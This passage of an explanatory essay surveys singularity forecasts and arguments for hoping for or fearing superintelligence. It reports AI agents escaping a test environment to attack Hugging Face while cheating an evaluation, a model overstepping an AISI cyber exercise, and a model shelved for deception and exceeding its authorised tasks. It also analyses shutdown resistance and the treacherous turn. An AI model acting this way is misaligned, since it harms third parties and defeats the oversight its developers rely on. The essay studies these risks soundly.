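Kurzweil's exponential trend and Modis's S-curve can at least be compared on when they predict the next milestone. According to Modis, the exponential trend implied milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve implied only one, in about 2033. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the early exponential milestones did not appear, and suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. He is right that milestones did not arrive every six days. But if the AI of 2026 counts as a milestone, it fits neither forecast, since it came later than the exponential trend implied and several years before the S-curve's date.

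### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) what economic statistics should look like if a singularity were approaching. He defines a singularity as the moment when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, which would double the economy in under four years.

In his model, growth depends crucially on how easily computers and software can replace the other inputs to production. If they replace them easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, the economy spends a growing share of its resources on computing, and growth accelerates because computing keeps improving. If they don't, even spectacular progress in computing eventually stops mattering. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10 percent a year, growth takes off after about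 70 years. Almost all income then goes to the owners of capital, although wages also rise extremely fast.

He applied six tests to American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous: elasticity close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s and then slowed |
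| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly |
| Hidden gains from computing show up in other industries | No |

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected, though Nordhaus calls one of those four ambiguous. Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line and put a singularity about a century or more away.

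The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about the following decades. Straight-line extrapolation assumes that the trends will not accelerate, which is the point in dispute, and Nordhaus himself calls it "primitive". His tests also cover the whole economy, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies and hardly change national statistics until the new systems had spread to other industries.

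### Popper on future knowledge

Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil of "unscientific historicism". The philosopher Karl Popper had made the word "historicism" famous. He used it for the belief that history follows laws which allow people to predict its course, and in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he offered a short argument against it:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
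2. Nobody can scientifically predict how their knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can scientifically predict the course of history.

The important step in Popper's argument is the second, that we can't predict the future growth of scientific knowledge. Someone who had predicted the theory of relativity in 1890, in enough detail to write it down, would have discovered it then. Popper thought this applied to any predictor, including a calculating machine. If he was right, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own later discoveries either.

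This is a convincing reason to think that people can't predict the content of future knowledge, but a much less convincing one to think they can't predict its pace. An insurance company can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. For decades, the chip industry predicted how many transistors would fit on a chip before anyone had invented the technology needed to fit them. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI's recent success in mathematics without knowing any of the proofs.

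In a separate argument about pace, Popper distinguished laws, which always hold, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produce them. He wrote that a trend thousands of years old can change within a decade. His example, given three years before von Foerster's paper, was population growth.

A singularity is harder to forecast than a trend because it is a change in the rate of progress. Past growth in chips or benchmark scores can't show that growth is about to become much faster. To predict that, a forecaster needs to explain what would cause the change.

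Good's argument predicts what will happen under stated conditions, a kind of prediction that Popper accepted. If machines can design better machines, the gains do not shrink too quickly, and nothing stops the process, an intelligence explosion follows. Its date is harder to predict, because it depends on when someone makes discoveries that nobody has made yet.

Popper's argument is just as awkward for a sceptic who is sure that the necessary discoveries will never come.

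### Vinge's horizon

Vinge went further than Popper. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set stories about beings beyond human understanding millions of years ahead, but now even stories about interplanetary travel seemed to lie beyond the wall. He thought people would have to discard their models of the world at the singularity.

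If we can know literally nothing about the world after the singularity, we can't know that machines will cure every disease or that they will kill everyone. Kurzweil's expectation that intelligence will spread from Earth and fill the universe would be as groundless as a prediction of human extinction.

Vinge did guess about that world, however. He admitted that he had "only analogies", mainly with the way people treat animals. He imagined, for example, that larger minds might use human-level ones as components, some only to process signals. But an analogy with animals is useful only if something about how powerful minds treat weaker ones stays the same across the singularity, and in that case we can predict at least part of what follows it.

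A defender of prediction can say that some things will stay the same. More intelligence will not make 91 a prime number or, as far as anyone knows, let a signal travel faster than light. Every machine will need energy. These constraints rule out some futures, but they may be very loose. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed per computer operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. More importantly, the laws of physics allow both a future in which machines look after people and one in which machines kill them.

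People could predict much more if they knew the machines' goals. They could foresee something about the results without understanding a superintelligence's methods, just as a weak chess player can foresee losing to Deep Blue. Vinge seems to have accepted a version of this. He compared people to someone about to start an avalanche, who can still choose the "initial conditions", but he added that the right nudge may not be clear.

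So even with the horizon, either hope or fear can be the more justified, depending on how much people can find out about the goals of the machines they build and on whether those goals stay the same as the machines improve. A person who knows neither what the goals are nor whether they will last has no basis for confidence in either direction.

### How the forecasts have done

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 and was wrong. In 1993 Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in about 2045. It is too early to call Vinge or Kurzweil right or wrong, since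 the 2029, 2030 and 2045 deadlines have not passed.

Vinge based his prediction largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others thought the gap might be as large as ten billion. If hardware power doubles every two years, it closes the smaller gap in about 20 years and the larger one in about 66. Even a perfectly reliable trend would therefore leave a range from 2012 to 2058, and the hardware would still need the right software. If a predicted date passes without a singularity, that is a good reason to distrust the next date calculated in the same way, but not to reject the idea of an intelligence explosion.

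More recent forecasters have usually made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

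| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

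The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. He had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

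He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread early benchmark scores. A score that has just risen from 2 to 4 percent may keep doubling, which would take it to 32 percent after three more steps. Someone who expected it to gain two points each time would predict 10 percent.

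Von Foerster trusted a trend for too long and Todd abandoned one too early, so no general rule about trends would have prevented both errors. Von Foerster needed to ask whether people would keep having as many children as they could support, and the AI forecasters needed to ask whether anything was about to stop the methods that had begun to work so well.

Todd's results make it hard to dismiss rapid progress just because most experts don't expect it. They are weaker evidence that experts are now underestimating the chance of a singularity. Many of the forecasts failed because progress stayed on the faster trend, so they are not independent mistakes. The forecasts also covered only 18 months and mostly concerned tests with clear answers. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment, and Todd's own forecast for the AI companies' revenue,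 $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

AI may become the best forecaster of its own progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how well they do on less ordinary ones, such as how one possible event would change the chances of another. Predicting a singularity would require answering such questions about an event with no precedent, so nobody could check the answers against similar cases.

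## The case for welcoming the singularity

People can hope for the singularity without knowing its date. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and later writers have supplied reasons that he left out. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Progress against disease, poverty and danger is slow mainly because intelligence is scarce.
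2. Machines can supply far more of it.
3. People will share in the results.
4. Until then, people will keep dying of things the machines could have prevented, so delay costs lives.
5. So people should want such machines, and soon.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption about risk, because a machine that could kill everyone might not be worth building even if the first four steps are true.

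### What more intelligence could speed up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the first two steps in detail in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

His best evidence comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

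Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, so that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He expects it to make nearly all natural infectious diseases preventable or treatable, reduce cancer by perhaps 95 percent, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because other things besides intelligence limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable however clever the forecaster is. Legal rules and people's habits slow progress, and no intelligence can break the laws of physics.

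These limits are also the main objection to step 1. Amodei answers that clever researchers can work around some of them, for example by replacing animal experiments with better tests on cells. Drugs that work very well also need less testing, and regulators approved the first mRNA Covid vaccines in nine months. But a drug against ageing is harder to test, because a ten-year trial can't show whether a 40-year-old will live to 150. Amodei admits that people might double the human lifespan and not yet know it. Researchers would need a reliable early sign that the drug was working.

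His tenfold figure remains a guess. CRISPR shows that some discoveries were possible before anyone noticed them, but not how many more are possible now. A list of past successes also leaves out the problems that ingenuity failed to solve.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both, "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". AI already helps with AI research, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Robots may eventually build more robots, along with the factories and data centres that AI needs.

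Altman expects all this to feel surprisingly normal. He predicts that people will get used to each new wonder, and that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes. He writes that exponential progress always looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back. That is true of any exponential curve, but it also means no point on the curve marks a break in history.

In July 2026 Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). An agent running on OpenAI's models had just escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The analyst Brian Jackson replied that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it, and that OpenAI could shut it down. The two men may mean different things by "singularity".

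### Whether people would share in the gains

Altman says that for a good outcome, developers must first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman partly concedes this by making his first condition the alignment problem, which nobody has solved.

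Amodei is less confident that poor countries will share in AI's benefits than that AI will advance medicine. Economic output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from new technology. Ten years of such growth would turn $2,000 into about $12,400, roughly China's level when he wrote. But AI can't easily remove corruption or make people trust a new treatment. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

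He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense. Workers can bargain for a share of what they produce because employers need them. If employers stop needing them, the gains could be enormous and still go mostly to the owners of the machines, much as in Nordhaus's simulation.

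Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI, so they have an interest in sounding hopeful. Amodei raises this himself, and says he has usually avoided talking about AI's benefits partly because it can sound like propaganda.

Ray Kurzweil expects people and computers to have essentially merged by about 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary. Sharing would then be less of a problem, because people who had merged would be part of the superintelligence and would not have to rely on the machines' goodwill. Altman also expects a merger, but a slow one in which some people "plug in" and many live much as before.

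Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with AI 16 years after it reaches human level. If an intelligence explosion happened in between, the machines could be far ahead before anyone could join them. A merger could also be too expensive for most people. And a brain connected to a vastly better mind might contribute little to their decisions.

### Brautigan's cybernetic meadow

Amodei took his title from Richard Brautigan's poem *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*. Brautigan wrote it in January 1967 at the California Institute of Technology, where he and another poet stayed in the guest suite of a student house for ten days, according to the campus article *Poets in Transit*. A small San Francisco press printed 1,500 copies of the collection and gave them all away, according to American Dust, a website about his work.

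The poem describes a meadow where mammals and computers live in harmony, and a forest where deer stroll past computers "as if they were flowers". People no longer have to work and have gone back to nature, and the machines look after everyone. Many readers take it as a sincere hippie utopia.

Others think Brautigan was mocking the idea. Each verse begins "I like to think" and is soon interrupted by an impatient aside, first "the sooner the better!", then "right now, please!" and finally "it has to be!" By the third aside, the speaker could be trying to convince himself. "Watched over" could describe what a nurse does or what a prison guard does. Brautigan was at least not in awe of clever people, since he wrote in another poem from the same stay, "I don't care how God-damn smart these guys are: I'm bored."

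Good thought that people might come to love the machines. In Brautigan's poem, the machines love people, who live much as the deer do. The people are safe for as long as the machines stay kind, but Brautigan gives no reason why they would.

### Goertzel's answer to Bostrom

Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build human-level AI, thinks the fears are exaggerated. In *Superintelligence*, his review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same main title, Goertzel (2015) accepts much of Bostrom's view. He agrees that machines could surpass people by an enormous margin, and expects this to happen well within the 16 years that Kurzweil allows.

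Goertzel complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a terrible outcome is possible, then often write as if they had shown it was likely. This is a fair criticism of any argument that only describes a worst case, but even a small chance of extinction would be a good reason for caution.

Goertzel also thinks their fears apply mainly to one kind of AI, the *reward-maximiser*, which tries to score as highly as possible on a fixed goal. If the goal is foolish, such as making paperclips, a very powerful reward-maximiser might turn everything into paperclips. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps reorganising itself and growing beyond what it was, in close contact with a changing world.

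Such a mind might well outgrow an obsession with paperclips, but it might also outgrow any concern for people. Goertzel concludes that the future is open and uncertain, "just as it has always been", which is a reason not to despair but hardly a reason to celebrate. AI companies have also come to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. That doesn't prove that today's systems maximise reward, but it makes it harder to dismiss the problem as limited to one abandoned approach.

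### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026) cites this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. He argues that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it.

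His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. If superintelligence could keep everyone that healthy, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Suppose there is also a chance *x* that it kills everyone immediately. Launching it then gives people more years on average if

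(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 97.1 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33.3 percent.

But most people who worry about the risk would rather delay superintelligence than forgo it, so the case for waiting depends on how much each year of delay lowers the risk. With 8.2 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many people as now die in 16 months. A year's delay would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by more than roughly three-quarters of a percentage point, assuming that superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during that year.

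Bostrom's own model calculates the wait that gives living people the most expected years of life. Some of his results are below.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
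| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits for safety work make sense when it progresses at a moderate pace. There is no point in waiting if the work achieves nothing, and the wait is short if it succeeds very quickly.

The model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live. At a 50 percent risk, a year of work that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by five points, so waiting is worthwhile. At a 10 percent risk, the same work lowers it by only one point, and waiting does more harm than good. In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

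That 2.5 percent death rate is too high for short delays. The real figure is about 0.76 percent, because most deaths come late in life and most people alive today are not yet old. With the real rate, the best policy in Bostrom's model is to wait until the risk is about 6 or 7 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that means waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months. Bostrom's conclusion that long waits are seldom worthwhile depends heavily on the simplified death rate.

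The best wait also depends on how much people value the distant future of their own lives. If they value a year of life 3 percent less for each year it lies in the future, the promise of 1,400 years loses much of its appeal. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait then rises from zero to 29 years.

The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little time to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

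Bostrom doesn't claim that his results settle what governments should do. His tentative advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence and then be ready to pause before using it widely. Researchers would probably learn more from testing the real system than from years of preparing for it. He worries that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or turn into a permanent ban. Others who share his hopes put more weight on slowing down, including Amodei, who called for it in 2026.

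### Whether only living people count

All these calculations assume a *person-affecting* view, which here means that only the interests of people alive now count. On an *impersonal* view, extinction is also bad because it prevents all future lives.

Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the extinction risk by a hundredth of a percentage point then saves 100 million expected lives, more than the 62 million lost to a year's delay, so even a tiny improvement in safety would justify waiting. Bostrom argued along these lines in 2003, when he wrote that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. In 2026 he deliberately left this argument for another paper.

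However, an impersonal view doesn't always favour delay. If nuclear war or an engineered disease has a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence could remove that danger, a year's delay is justified only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic asked how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. The critic thought practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, though on Bostrom's assumptions it would hardly matter. Bostrom replied that governments give little weight to people in future millennia and that it is useful to work out what a serious moral view implies. Another participant cited a survey in which people, asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

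The critic seems right that many living people care whether humanity continues, and even mild concern is enough to change the result. If each of a trillion future people counted only a hundredth as much as someone alive today, together they would still outweigh the whole present population.

### Hopes that need only useful AI

Many of the hopes in this argument don't require an intelligence explosion. Amodei's geniuses are faster and more numerous than human ones, but they don't have to be vastly cleverer. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but expects slow experiments and other constraints to limit its effect on the rest of science. If returns diminish and the explosion never happens, most of his medical predictions could still come true. A merger of minds and a life expectancy of 1,400 years probably need superintelligence, though people might build it gradually.

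The argument from delay is weaker if ordinary AI can cure most diseases, because people will no longer die at today's rate while they wait for superintelligence. Bostrom accepts the principle. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer.

He doubts that weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need long trials and take time to reach the whole world. But a superintelligence's medicines would face some of the same delays. The more that weaker AI can improve medicine, the less people lose by waiting for superintelligence.

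## The case for fearing the singularity

Bostrom's calculations about delay treat the risk of extinction as an input, and the answer changes a great deal depending on whether that risk is 5 percent or 80. The best-known argument for a high figure comes from his own 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give it a reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
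3. An intelligence explosion would leave people little time to correct mistakes.
4. So a mistake in the goals of the first such machine may be permanent.

A superintelligent machine could endanger people without hating them if it had a goal that it could achieve better with the land, energy and materials they depend on. In 1998, Good wrote that he expected human extinction and blamed competition between countries, but this argument would apply even if one careful country built the machine alone.

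### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom calls step 1 the *orthogonality thesis*, because he thinks intelligence and goals can vary independently, like two directions at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. If a programmer reverses the scoring rule of a strong chess program, it will search for bad moves as thoroughly as it used to search for good ones.

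The main objection is that greater intelligence may bring moral insight, a possibility Chalmers raised in his 2010 paper. If Immanuel Kant was right that fully rational beings act morally, a superintelligence might behave better than people do. But it might desire anything if reason only serves our desires, as David Hume argued. Bostrom answers that he doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because a machine could be superb at planning without being rational in Kant's sense.

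Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2022 that this answer switches between two meanings of intelligence. An intelligence explosion is supposed to produce *general* intelligence, and a generally intelligent being can ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. They seem right, but it might not reach the answer people hope for. A con artist may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. A machine would also have to judge its goals by some standard, which might come from those same goals.

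The orthogonality thesis, even if true, shows only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, which was Goertzel's complaint. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is likely. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy.

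The comparison with evolution is instructive but imperfect. Engineers can watch for bad behaviour and retrain a system, which evolution could not do. Today's systems also learn from a vast amount of human writing, so their goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that pessimists assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models seem to have a mixture of human-like motives. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that the pessimists' view is "a carefully argued conclusion", not an assumption.

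Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require the machine to have a single goal, since a hundred strange goals could leave people out just as one could. Whether those goals include some real concern for people matters more, because even a little might be enough. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that controlled the solar system could leave us that light while giving up almost nothing. Christiano thinks AI might well care about people that much. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a man with $170 billion won't hand you $77 just because it is the same tiny fraction of his fortune. That is true of a man who doesn't care about you at all, but Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether the machine would care.

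### Gaining resources and staying switched on

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any machine with goals would protect itself and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this into a list of five subgoals that help with most other goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining resources. A machine doesn't have to value its own survival to protect itself. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee would try to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from fetching the coffee.

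Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, there is a nine in ten chance that its top choice requires staying on. With 99 other outcomes, the chance rises to 99 in 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in 2021 for a large class of simple environments.

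Training doesn't choose goals at random, though, so the count is weak evidence of which goals a particular training method will produce. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that the conclusion is weaker than Bostrom suggests even if goals are random. He showed that rational agents would lean towards keeping their goals, keeping their options open and leaving less to chance, but would have no general lean towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources.

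The argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of agent than others. A machine with goals for the world fifty years from now has much more reason to keep itself running than one that answers a question and then stops. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from many separate services, each with a limited task.

Bostrom replies that even a limited goal can create unlimited work. An AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it counted them correctly, so it might keep building better counting equipment forever. This argument applies to an AI that tries to make success as likely as possible, but not to one that stops when it is 99 percent sure.

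Another of Bostrom's 2014 examples was an AI that converted the solar system into computer hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026 without doing anything like this. Claude is not a superintelligence, so this doesn't refute Bostrom, but it is a small piece of evidence that a machine can solve a very hard problem without ruthlessly pursuing resources.

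The difficulty for Drexler's proposal is mostly commercial. Companies are building agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, because customers will pay for them. The argument about subgoals is most plausible for these agents.

### Getting it right the first time

A weak machine with bad goals would have a reason to cooperate, because people could retrain it or shut it down. Once it became strong enough to resist, that reason would disappear and it could stop cooperating. Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*. If he is right, people can't tell from good behaviour in tests whether a machine shares their goals or is cooperating only until it can resist them.

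Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe as much as they like on the ground, but they can't repair it after launch, and conditions in space always differ somewhat from those in the laboratory. Similarly, researchers can only study machines too weak to overpower them, but their methods then have to work on a machine strong enough to do so.

The usual objection is that progress will be gradual, with each system only a little more capable than the last, so people can discover and correct mistakes while they still do little harm. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but denies that they can learn nothing from the failures before it. That seems right. A treacherous machine would also have to be good at deception from the start, and early attempts would probably be clumsy.

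How much people could learn from each flaw depends on the speed of the explosion. Suppose systems become three times as capable every year, and researchers need six months to find and fix a serious flaw. By the time the fix is ready, the newest systems are about 1.7 times as capable as the ones that revealed the flaw. If progress becomes ten times faster but repairs still take six months, the newest systems are 243 times as capable. AI might also speed up the repairs, but people would then have to trust the AI that made them. Good faced the same difficulty, because he expected the machine to tell people how to control it.

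The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the steps of a similar argument in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
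| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| Humanity loses nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. Soares, who reviewed the report, put the total at 77 percent or more. Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, moderate doubts about several steps make the conclusion unlikely. Yudkowsky objects that people who make such calculations usually give the later steps too little probability, because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. All these figures are judgements, and the gap between 5 and 77 percent suggests how little anyone has established.

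### A century of change in ten years

Rapid technological progress could cause serious trouble even if every machine did exactly what people told it to. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

They start from the world's total research effort, which grows by less than 5 percent a year, and estimate that the thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the thinking done by people. This makes little difference while AI's share is small, but total effort rises sharply at about the time AI catches up. For example, if human researchers supply a constant 100 units of effort and AI supplies one unit that grows tenfold every year, the total goes from 101 units to 110 after one year, 200 after two and 1,100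 after three.

To show what an intelligence explosion might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. People land on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been given only 24 hours to decide.

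The danger of faster technological change is that human thought and discussion would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If technology moved ten times as fast, a month's delay would matter as much as ten months does now.

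Some of the resulting dangers are worse if the machines are obedient. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Someone who controlled a large number of obedient machines would need far fewer people. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about new weapons, a race to claim resources in space, and what rights digital minds should have.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence would solve some of these problems, but others will arrive before it does. Some solutions also work only if people adopt them early. For example, rival countries or companies may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner will have little reason to agree afterwards.

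The forecast of a hundred years of progress in ten is uncertain for the same reasons as any forecast of an intelligence explosion, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in fields that need long experiments, such as drug development. But their argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Governments already struggle to keep up with AI, and even progress three times as fast would make this much harder.

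### How current systems behave

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but the behaviour of today's systems is some evidence of how well alignment works. In an exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

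The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents running on OpenAI's models was more serious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Such sacrifices can be consistent with Bostrom's expectation that machines would protect themselves, because on his account a machine protects itself only to help achieve its goal. If a thousand copies share a goal, losing one may barely affect their chance of achieving it.

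Both incidents fit the claim that a harmless goal can lead a machine to harmful methods. Neither shows a machine trying to gain lasting power, and people noticed and stopped the behaviour. Amodei worries about the same behaviour in stronger systems. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The case shows that a newer model can be less well aligned than an older one. Supporters of gradual progress can point out that the tests found the problem and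 the company acted on it, but tests catch only the failures that appear during testing.

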